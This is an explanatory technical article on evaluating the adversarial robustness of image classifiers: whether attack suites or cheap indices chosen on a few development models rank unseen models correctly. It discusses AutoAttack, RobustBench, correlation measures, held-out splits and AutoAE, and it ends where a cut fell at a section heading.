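# Whether a robustness test suite chosen on a few models predicts the robustness of unseen models

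## What does a small robustness suite try to predict?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook example, an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list) correctly labels a picture of a frog, but labels it a truck after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice. A model is robust to the extent that such changes don't cause errors. Researchers measure robustness mostly by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still gets right.

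Thorough attacks take a lot of computing, so evaluators run many attacks, images or prompts on a handful of models, keep the few tests that seem most informative, and use those on all other models. The tests they keep form a test suite. The models whose results guided the choice are its development models, and any model that played no part in the choice is an unseen model. If the purpose is to compare models, the suite is useful only when it ranks unseen models in roughly the same order as a thorough evaluation would.

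### Robust accuracy, and why it is usually unknown

A threat model defines "slightly" by specifying which changes an attacker may make and how large they may be. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) represents the threat model as a set Δ of permitted perturbations. For an image x with true label y, an attack succeeds if it finds some δ in Δ for which the model's highest-scoring class on x + δ is not y. The most studied sets limit the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values independently by up to eight steps. This limit is small enough that the picture should keep its true label. The attacker also has full knowledge of the model, which researchers call the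 white-box setting.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Nobody can try every perturbation, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with up to 17 permitted settings each. There is also no known shortcut that always works. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

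Robust accuracy can be computed exactly for some smaller networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, worked with networks whose units pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Once it is known which units are passing on their input and which are outputting zero, the network is a linear function, and searching for an adversarial example is easy. Many units cannot switch between these two states inside the permitted region. Each remaining unit needs a yes-or-no variable, and k such variables give up to 2^k cases to search. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.1, the method found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the others, so the classifier's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

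The method handled networks of more than 100,000 units, but its success depends heavily on the network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that exact verification runs much more slowly on normally trained networks than on some networks whose training made them easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's yearly contest still compares scalability and speed. Evaluators work with bounds for the large classifiers at the top of the robustness rankings.

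### Upper bounds and slack

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. The inputs on which every attack in a suite fails therefore include all the truly robust ones, plus some whose weakness the suite missed. On a fixed set of test inputs, this means measured robust accuracy is never below the true value, and adding an attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

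The software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues includes an example run on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 correctly before any attack. One strong attack makes it misclassify 19 of those, which leaves 27 correct, or 54% of the 50. A second attack, run only on those 27, causes one more error and lowers accuracy to 52%. A simpler attack on the same 50 images had left accuracy at 58%.

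The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set under a stronger evaluation than the one in this run. The score here is lower because this run used only 50 images, which gives a standard error of about seven points at this level. Unlike dropping attacks, which can only raise a score, dropping images can raise or lower it.

A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. One five-layer network on RobustBench's public leaderboard has a proven lower bound of 32.24% and a measured score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most classifiers, the proven lower bound is much too low to be useful.

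Call the difference between measured and true robust accuracy the slack. It is never negative on a fixed test set, and for two models A and B simple subtraction gives:

measured(A) − measured(B) = [true(A) − true(B)] + [slack(A) − slack(B)]

A suite can rank two models in the wrong order only if their slack differs. If it overstates every model's robustness by exactly ten points, the scores are badly wrong but the ranking is still correct. Now suppose model A is truly 50% robust and measures 52%, while model B is truly 51% robust and measures 51%. Both measurements are close, but the suite ranks A above B because A's two points of extra slack outweigh B's true lead of one point. Models near the top of a ranking, where people look first, often differ by a point or less, so small differences in slack matter most there.

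### AutoAttack and RobustBench

True robust accuracy can't be measured in practice, so a small suite predicts a reference robust accuracy, which is the score from a stronger evaluation that takes more compute. For image classifiers, that evaluation is usually AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool.

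The first attack, APGD-CE, refines an older method called projected gradient descent. At each step, it computes which pixel changes would most increase the model's error, moves the image in that direction, and brings it back into the permitted region if it has left. The user picks the step size in the older method, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

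CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. The second attack, APGD-DLR, avoids this problem by using a ratio of differences between output scores, so the constant cancels. It targets nine wrong classes in turn. One model in Croce and Hein's evaluation had an accuracy of 79.67% under APGD-CE but 41.16% under APGD-DLR.

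The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, rather than the largest error within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the model's output scores, and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and a success by any of them counts against the model. Croce and Hein ran it with fixed settings on 49 deterministic models from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

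Under these settings, an image that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks has gone through 100 steps of the first attack, 900 of the second, 900 of the third and 5,000 queries of the fourth. For a model with a robust accuracy of about 74% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Square Attack alone needs about 37 million queries. Robust models take the most computation to test because fewer of their images drop out early.

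RobustBench is the leaderboard built around this evaluation. To keep scores comparable, Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradients hard to follow without being more robust. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not succeed where those attacks failed. This rule is based on a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when Square Attack was run with thirty restarts instead of one.

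By July 2026 the leaderboard held 186 robust models on four tracks, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The largest track, CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, had 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. Each entry shows an AutoAttack score and a "best known" score, which is the lowest from any evaluation. The leaderboard ranks models by the "best known" score.

The top two models on that track are a real instance of the example with models A and B. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench, at 73.71% on both measures. MeanSparse ranks second, and is the same network with an added operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under gradient attacks adapted to the operator. AutoAttack therefore has at least 2.18 points of slack on MeanSparse, enough to put it 1.57 points ahead of the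 first network instead of 0.61 behind. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and names MeanSparse as the most robust model on the track. The top two entries switch order in the same way on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The corrected order is provisional, because even the best known scores are upper bounds.

### Equal slack on some models, unequal on others

Croce and Hein published separate scores for each of AutoAttack's component attacks, so a single attack can serve as a very small suite, with the whole of AutoAttack as the reference. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. On the ten models that AutoAttack ranks highest, Square Attack alone overstates robust accuracy by between 7.1 and 10.3 points, a large error but a similar one for all ten. It orders 44 of the 45 pairs of models as AutoAttack does, and the pair it swaps differs by only 0.13 points. APGD-CE alone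 also gets 44 pairs right, and its scores are much closer, between 0.7 and 4.1 points too high. An evaluator who had seen only these ten models would reasonably choose APGD-CE.

That choice would work poorly for the remaining 15 models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for three of the first ten models and two of the other 15.

| Model, by the authors of its defence | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone | APGD-CE alone |
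|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 66.63 | 61.74 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 87.03 | 49.25 | 58.12 | 51.72 |
| Kumari and colleagues, 2019 | 87.80 | 49.12 | 58.20 | 51.80 |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 90.25 | 36.45 | 66.88 | 71.40 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 89.48 |

APGD-CE alone ranks first, out of 25 models, a model on which AutoAttack breaks every image. It also ranks three other models above the one that AutoAttack ranks first, though none of the three has a robust accuracy above 37% under AutoAttack. Square Attack's ranking is less wrong, but it also puts three weak models in the top places. The slack was nearly equal across ten models, but this did not hold for other models.

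Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks already overfit to two well-known defended models, because many researchers test new attacks on them. On one of these models, the best and second-best attacks differ by only 0.03 points.

### What evaluators select, and for what purpose

Evaluators can shrink a test suite in three ways, each with different risks. They can select attack procedures, which are algorithms that compute new adversarial inputs against each model tested. They can select frozen inputs, which are altered images or prompts made once and given unchanged to every model. Or they can keep the attacks and select a subset of the test items.

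Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, cut both attacks and test images to fit a limited computing budget. Wang dropped FAB from AutoAttack, reduced the steps per attack from 100 to 40, and used a fixed quarter of the test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The scores came out about half a point above the leaderboard's. Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because every model was tested with the same settings. But the same settings can overestimate robustness by different amounts for different models, as APGD-CE does in the table above. A better defence is that the excess was about half a point throughout. Wang dropped FAB because it posed no threat to the models in the study, so that choice was based on development models. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, FAB was the strongest single attack on four of the 25 models.

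Frozen inputs require the least computation, since each one needs a single pass through the model. RobustBench uses them for its separate ranking on common corruptions, where every classifier is tested on the same images with added fog, noise or blur. No attacker chooses these corruptions, and the score is an average over them instead of a worst case. When the frozen inputs are adversarial, the score is still an upper bound on robustness, because a model that fails on a permitted perturbation is not robust on that image, even if the perturbation was computed against another model. But images computed against one model match that model's weak spots, so the bound is likely to be tighter for that model than for one with different weak spots.

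People also want two things from a suite. Some want to expose failures by finding inputs that break a model, so that its developers can repair it or decide not to release it. For this purpose, slack should be low on whichever model is being tested. Others want to rank models, and they usually judge a suite by its rank correlation with the reference. For ranking, slack should vary little from one model to the next.

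Square Attack ranks the ten leading models well but misses failures on 7 to 10% of the test images. A suite can also expose more failures yet rank models less accurately. In the earlier example, models A and B are truly 50% and 51% robust. If a weak suite measures them at 53% and 54%, it ranks them correctly. Adding an attack that happens to suit B's architecture could then uncover two more percentage points of failures in B but none in A, changing the scores to 53% and 52%. The suite would now expose more failures and measure B more accurately, but it would rank the two models in the wrong order.

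## How is agreement with reference robust accuracy measured?

To check whether a suite ranks unseen models correctly, an evaluator runs both the suite and the reference evaluation on those models and compares the scores. Researchers compare language model benchmarks in the same way, which Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. Another version of that work, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covers more than 40 benchmarks. It reports that no standard procedure exists and that overlooked choices of method can change the measured agreement considerably.

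### Four measures on one invented table

For model i, let yᵢ be the reference robust accuracy and xᵢ the suite's prediction of it. In the simplest case, xᵢ is just the robust accuracy measured with the suite. The estimation gap is the absolute difference between the two, and evaluators usually average it over all n models:

gapᵢ = |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The other three measures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie to a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ as the mean scores, it is:

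r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. If no models tie, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, the formula simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's τ (tau) takes the models two at a time. If the two lists agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

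Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.6 therefore means 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0 means half are, the same as guessing.

Here are six invented models and two invented suites, with all scores in per cent.

| Model | Reference | Suite P | Suite Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 71 | 82 |
| B | 69 | 72 | 81 |
| C | 68 | 73 | 80 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 67 |
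| E | 45 | 47 | 57 |
| F | 35 | 40 | 47 |

For suite P, the gaps are 1, 3, 5, 2, 2 and 5 points, so the mean gap is 3 points. The mean scores are 60 for the suite and 57 for the reference, and the deviations from these means give r = 1,032/√(1,012 × 1,066) = 0.994. Models A and C each differ by two ranks between the suite and the reference, so Σdᵢ² is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Three of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order (A and B, A and C, B and C), so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60.

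| Measure | Suite P | Suite Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimation gap, in points | 3 | 12 |
| Pearson's r | 0.994 | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.77 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.60 | 1 |

Suite P has an almost perfect Pearson's r, yet it reverses the order of the top three models, A, B and C. Computed on those three alone, its r is −1. Pearson's r gives most weight to models far from the average, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also points out, and suite P correctly reflects the large differences between strong and weak models. The reversal may not matter to someone choosing the most robust model, who will pick C and lose two points of robust accuracy, but someone checking whether a new defence improves on the last one will get the wrong answer.

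Suite Q overstates every model's robust accuracy by 12 points but ranks all the models correctly. None of the three correlations can detect this error, because adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged. An evaluator who measured the excess on the development models could subtract it and predict the reference scores of unseen models exactly, provided the excess is the same on those models. The gap is the more useful measure for an evaluator who needs to know whether a model passes a threshold. For ranking, τ is the easiest of the correlations to interpret, since it counts pairs of models.

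### How much ten models can show

Robustness studies often compare about ten models, and ten models form 45 pairs. Each swapped pair moves from C to D, which lowers τ by 2/45, or 0.044. Three swapped pairs give a τ of 0.87, four give 0.82 and five give 0.78, so if one suite's τ is 0.04 higher than another's, it has one fewer swapped pair.

The usual 95% confidence interval for r uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), with both ends converted back to r, where n is the number of models. For r = 0.9, it runs from about 0.62 to 0.98 with 10 models, and from 0.82 to 0.94 with 45. Ten models form 45 pairs, but n is still 10 because the pairs aren't independent. Each model belongs to nine of them, and a single model with unusual slack can put all nine in the wrong order. For τ, a common approximation applies the same transformation with 1.96 ×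 √[0.437/(n − 4)], which gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.93 for a τ of 0.82 on ten models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares model rankings across language-model benchmarks, doesn't count comparisons with fewer than twenty shared models as evidence either way.

Both formulas assume that the models are drawn independently from one population, but leaderboard models rarely are. The top two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench are the same network with and without one added operator. Other entries share an architecture, a training recipe or a set of extra training images. A suite that works on one model will probably work on closely related ones, so ten related models provide less evidence about the suite than ten unrelated ones.

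Repeating the evaluation of ten models with five random seeds gives fifty scores, but the sample is still only ten models. The seeds show how much the result depends on chance in the attack, such as its starting point. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that intervals come out too narrow when the calculation ignores dependence between observations. It recommends resampling whole groups, which here means drawing a model together with all its seeds, or a model family together with all its members.

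This kind of resampling is called the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval, and its meaning depends on what the evaluator redraws. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) works out the options for automatic scores of text summaries, which researchers validate by their correlation with human judgements. Redrawing the test inputs shows how the correlation might change for the same summarization systems on other inputs, while redrawing the systems shows how it might change for other systems on the same inputs. Redrawing both covers both sources of uncertainty. To support a claim about unseen models, the evaluator needs to redraw the models.

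Extra test inputs do little to narrow such an interval. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored the systems on many more documents than earlier work had. On two data sets, intervals computed by resampling both systems and inputs narrowed by 14% and 12%, but those computed by resampling only systems narrowed by 1% and 6%. By the same logic, testing ten classifiers on more images is a poor substitute for testing more classifiers.

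*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of changes in companies, and compares the benchmark's ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes. The two rankings agree with a ρ of 0.92. The paper states that the interval for ρ holds the benchmark ranking fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the benchmark scores. The result also depends heavily on a few test cases, as leaving out two changes at US banks lowers ρ to 0.73.

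The reference also has sampling error. If two classifiers give different results on 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.3 points. The order of two models half a point apart could easily change on a fresh set of images, so even a perfect suite might not reproduce it. *STRABLE* (2026) derives the expected τ between two independent benchmarks of equal size and finds that, once they are large, the remaining disagreement depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart. A τ somewhat below 1 may therefore be due only to near-ties in the reference.

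### What distorts a correlation

The models' spread in performance matters as much as their number. When the spread is narrow, small errors can reorder the models, which lowers correlations. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found relatively low correlations on one category of test where every model scored between 90 and 95%. In *The Price of Intelligence*, accuracy on one benchmark has a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow band of ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) removes benchmarks on which the normalised gap between the best and the median model is below 0.05 before it correlates any rankings. This is sensible for testing whether two benchmarks measure the same thing, but it would be a mistake for ranking the leading models, because that depends on the small differences between them.

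A very wide range has the opposite effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), a study of automatic scores for machine translation, warns that one outlying system can make the Pearson correlation look strong or hide a real correlation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats the warning and adds that a high correlation may be partly due to luck in one round of data collection.

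Rank correlations resist outliers better, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose a suite is tested on ten defended and ten undefended classifiers, and it separates the two groups perfectly but orders the models within each group at random. It then correctly orders all 100 pairs with one model from each group and about half of the other 90. So τ is about 100/190, or 0.53, even though the suite is useless for choosing among defences.

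The choice of models can even determine whether a correlation appears. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. An earlier study had found that models with more adversarial robustness also cope better with corruptions such as noise and blur. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this result on a similar selection of models, with a correlation of 0.65, but found no significant correlation across all 326.

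Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, is another common source of agreement. A model that gets an unaltered image wrong counts as failing on that image under any attack, so clean accuracy sets a ceiling on both the suite's score and the reference score. If the models differ widely in clean accuracy, the two lists will agree to some extent even when the attacks in the suite are poor. Hesse and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. An evaluator can also compute a partial correlation, which measures how far x and y agree after removing what a straight line in a third quantity z explains of each:

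r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √{[1 − r(x, z)²][1 − r(y, z)²]}

The simplest check is to rank the models by clean accuracy alone and see how much more closely the suite's ranking agrees with reference robust accuracy. *RehearsalBench* includes similar baselines. Ranking its models by price puts 67% of pairs in the right order (τ = 0.34), and ranking them by a popular leaderboard based on users' votes does so for 60% of the pairs it covers (τ = 0.20). A new test would have to beat 0.34 to be worth using.

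Some agreement comes from attacks that the suite shares with the reference. When the suite consists of one of AutoAttack's four attacks, run in the same way, its estimation gap is exactly the share of images that only the omitted attacks break. For the model by Carmon and colleagues in the previous section, only 2.21% of the images separate APGD-CE from the whole of AutoAttack. Sharing attacks therefore makes agreement high unless the omitted attacks break many more images for some models than for others. A suite and reference that share attacks also miss the same weaknesses. A perfect copy of AutoAttack would have a τ of 1 but would still rank MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, where it ranks second under adapted attacks. RobustBench's "best known" scores are a better reference, at least for models that someone has attacked by other means.

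### Which models to hold out

All of these measures need to be computed on models that the evaluator did not use to choose the suite, because the choice otherwise inflates the result. Suppose 100 candidate suites all have a true τ of 0.6, and the evaluator tests each one on the same ten models. If the suites' errors are independent, the approximation given above implies that the highest-scoring suite will typically show a τ of about 0.88. The errors of real suites tend to be correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but the winner's score on its development models would still be too high.

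The most common remedy is to divide the models at random. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which looks for small sets of benchmarks that predict a model's other scores, splits its models into ten groups, holds out each group in turn and selects benchmarks using the other nine. It repeats this for five random divisions, which gives 50 splits. The evaluator has to select the suite afresh in every split, because holding out models achieves nothing if they were already used to choose the suite.

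Random splits test interpolation, meaning prediction for models from the same population as the development models. They give overly optimistic results when the population contains near-copies. If an evaluator randomly divided the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench into ten groups, MeanSparse and the network it modifies would land in different groups about nine times out of ten, so when one counted as unseen, the other would usually be among the development models.

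Holding out whole families of models avoids this. An evaluator can leave out every model that has a certain architecture, comes from one laboratory, or was fine-tuned from the same base. Machine translation shows why a measure checked on one kind of system may fail on the next. BLEU, an automatic score for translations, correlated poorly with human judgements in most years from 2006 to 2012. *Tangled up in BLEU* suggests that the likely reason was strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. In the last three years the paper covers, most systems were neural, and most automatic scores correlate highly with human judgement. Someone who had checked BLEU only on neural systems would have had no sign that it undervalued rule-based ones.

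A split by release date uses older models to choose the suite and newer ones to test it. This most closely matches how people use a suite, since they choose it first and then apply it to models released later. Newer models also tend to be stronger, so a date split usually tests extrapolation beyond the range of the development models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found that prediction gets markedly worse for models stronger than those used to fit it.

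Interpolation and extrapolation differ by degree. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues this for maps, where researchers predict values at unmeasured places. Random splits suit measurements scattered randomly over the map, while splits by area suit predictions for new regions. Many real cases fall in between because the measurements cluster in a few places. Leaderboard models cluster too, since many are variants of a few popular networks. An evaluator should therefore report both how the split was made and how far the unseen models are from the development models in strength and design.

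### A cheap index tested on ten leaderboard models

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a τ of 0.82 between AutoAttack and RDI, an index that involves no attack. RDI uses the values in a network's next-to-last layer for 500 images. It takes the average distance between the centres of different classes, subtracts the average distance of images from the centre of their own class, and divides the result by the first average. The idea is that tight, well-separated classes should be harder to confuse. Computing RDI takes about 12 seconds per model on a GPU. The table lists the ten CIFAR-10 models tested, all from RobustBench.

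| Model, by first author and year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, 2022 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 0.76 |
| Wang, 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 0.78 |
| Rebuffi, 2021, larger | 92.23 | 66.56 | 0.68 |
| Gowal, 2021, larger | 88.74 | 66.10 | 0.72 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 0.65 |
| Rebuffi, 2021, smaller | 87.33 | 64.58 | 0.63 |
| Xu, 2023 | 93.69 | 63.89 | 0.59 |
| Gowal, 2021, smaller | 87.50 | 63.38 | 0.61 |
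| Sehwag, 2021 | 87.30 | 60.27 | 0.48 |
| Wong, 2020 | 83.34 | 43.21 | 0.34 |

In these figures, RDI puts three pairs in the wrong order, which gives a τ of 0.87. The reported 0.82 corresponds to four swapped pairs, or to an average over seeds. Talluri gives 0.82 for RDI in one place, but elsewhere gives 0.78 for RDI alone and 0.82 for a pipeline that combines it with two other checks. With ten models, these values of τ differ by one or two swapped pairs. The models in the three swapped pairs differ by 0.38, 0.46 and 0.51 points under AutoAttack, which is close to the sampling error of the reference. One of these pairs is the top two models, so RDI ranks the wrong model first, but the difference is too small to matter much.

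Talluri gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.71 to 0.93 for "10 models × 5 seeds". The paper says that the seeds change which images go into the index and where the attacks start, but not whether the bootstrap redraws models. Resampling the seeds alone could not produce an interval that reaches 0.71, because the standard deviation of τ across the five seeds was 0.03, and five values with that spread can't lie more than about 0.06 from their mean. Talluri may have redrawn models, or may have treated the fifty combinations of model and seed as separate observations, which would make the interval too narrow. The approximation for ten independent models gives 0.56 to 0.93, and even that is optimistic because eight of the ten are versions of one architecture, the Wide ResNet, and two papers supplied two models each.

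Clean accuracy accounts for part of the agreement. On its own, it correlates with AutoAttack accuracy at a τ of 0.64 and an r of 0.81, though r falls to 0.68 without the weakest model, the entry by Wong. RDI's r with AutoAttack accuracy is 0.94 with that model and 0.96 without it. Its partial correlation given clean accuracy is 0.86, so on these ten models the index adds information beyond clean accuracy.

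Whether it would do so on others is unknown, because the test had no unseen models. Talluri used the same ten models to set the index's boundaries between high, moderate and low robustness, choosing the boundaries that agreed best with AutoAttack, and acknowledges that the method needs testing on other data sets. All ten also have defences that stand up reasonably well to AutoAttack. The table includes no models like those in the previous section that looked strong under APGD-CE and then collapsed.

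### Networks that all score near zero

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) published NAS-Bench-201-R, a collection with plenty of models. They took all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard catalogue of small architectures and attacked each one with four methods: FGSM, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the error; projected gradient descent; APGD-CE; and Square Attack. Limits on the change per pixel value ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and beyond. The networks had only ordinary training, with no adversarial examples.

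*Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) used this collection to test a formula that predicts a network's robustness from its weights before training. At a limit of 0.1/255, τ was 0.38 for all four attacks. At larger limits, it rose under FGSM, fell slightly under projected gradient descent, and vanished under Square Attack and APGD. Feng and colleagues suspect that the data are the cause. Under projected gradient descent at 8/255, the accuracy of these networks is close to zero, so their order depends on the few images they happen to classify correctly. If many models score exactly zero, they tie, and tied pairs count towards neither C nor D.

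The same collapse occurs on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues use a robustness score that takes little compute and combines FGSM with projected gradient descent. When they replaced it with AutoAttack, the average over 326 models fell from 0.20 to 0.04, because nearly every model without a defence dropped below 0.1. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.64, but this mostly reflects how they rank models with almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so it is weak evidence of how they would rank defended models.

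However, low scores are probably not the whole explanation for NAS-Bench-201-R. Jung and colleagues found that rankings agree better under the same attack at different strengths than under different attacks. They also searched for the network with the highest accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, a limit at which many networks still score well. The best search method found networks that averaged 69.10%, close to the collection's best of 69.24%. Under APGD at the same limit, those networks averaged 23.18%, while the best network in the collection reached 54.02%. So FGSM accuracy was a poor predictor of which networks ranked highest under APGD, even where scores were well above zero.

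Feng and colleagues responded by building Tiny-RobustBench, a set of 223 networks that they trained on adversarial examples at 8/255. These networks keep a useful share of their accuracy under attack, and their scores are well spread out. The new formula reached a τ of 0.33, the highest of the eight they compared. With 223 models, the interval is fairly narrow, about 0.25 to 0.41 by the approximation used above. The agreement is still weak, because a τ of 0.33 means the formula ordered about two thirds of pairs correctly.

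MGM, a formula designed to predict clean accuracy, had a τ of −0.29 with robust accuracy on the same networks. On Talluri's ten models, by contrast, higher clean accuracy went with higher robust accuracy. An adjustment for clean accuracy fitted to one group of models may therefore be wrong for another.

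## Do attacks selected on one classifier work on other classifiers?

The RDI index is meant to predict robust accuracy without attacking the model. An evaluator can instead run fewer attacks, choosing the combination that breaks the most images on a development model for the least computation. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated this choice with AutoAE in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. They chose the attacks on one ordinary model, then ran them without retuning on the leading models of the time.

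### How AutoAE picks attacks

Each candidate in AutoAE is a pair, made up of an attack and the number of steps it may take. A set of pairs forms an attack ensemble, which succeeds on an image if at least one of its attacks fools the model. Let Q(E) be the share of images on which ensemble E succeeds, out of those the model classifies correctly before any attack. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble. In each round it adds the attack a and step count t with the largest gain in success per step:

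[Q(E + (a, t)) − Q(E)] / t

AutoAE stops when no pair adds any success, or when the best pair would exceed the total step budget. If the ensemble contains the same attack twice, AutoAE drops the shorter run.

Suppose the development model classifies 100 images correctly. Attack X breaks 40 of them in 50 steps, Y breaks 45 in 100 steps, and Z breaks 12 in 50 steps. AutoAE picks X first because it breaks the most images per step, 0.8. If Y breaks the same 40 images as X plus five others, adding Y gains only those five, or 0.05 per step. If Z shares only two images with X, adding Z gains ten, or 0.2 per step. AutoAE therefore picks Z next, although Y on its own breaks almost four times as many images.

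Diminishing returns of this kind are what mathematicians call submodularity. A new pair adds exactly those images that it breaks and the ensemble does not. A larger ensemble leaves fewer unbroken images, so a pair can never add more to it than to a smaller ensemble that it contains. For any ensembles E and E′ and any pair p:

Q(E + E′ + p) − Q(E + E′) ≤ Q(E + p) − Q(E)

This property gives the greedy rule a guarantee. Let T be the number of steps AutoAE uses in total, and let Q* be the highest success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in T steps. Suppose that at some point AutoAE's ensemble falls short of Q* by Δ. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close this shortfall in T steps, a gain of at least Δ/T per step. Because returns diminish, at least one pair in the best ensemble must achieve that rate when added alone. AutoAE picks the pair with the highest rate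 of all, so a round of t steps leaves a shortfall of at most Δ(1 − t/T). If the m rounds use t₁, …, tₘ steps, which sum to T, the final shortfall is at most:

Q* × (1 − t₁/T) × … × (1 − tₘ/T) ≤ Q* × (1 − 1/m)ᵐ < Q*/e

AutoAE therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate.

This guarantee is weak for ranking models. If the best ensemble would break 45% of the images, AutoAE could break only 28% and still meet the guarantee. It would then report a robust accuracy of 72%, when the best ensemble would give 55%. The guarantee also applies only to the model, images and candidate attacks used for selection. On another classifier each attack breaks a different set of images, so Q is a different function, and a pair that added ten points on the development model may add nothing. Selecting on several models at once doesn't remove the problem. The average of their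 success rates is still submodular, so the 63% holds for that average, but the proof doesn't cover other models, and only experiments can show whether the ensemble works on them.

### From one development model to the leaderboard

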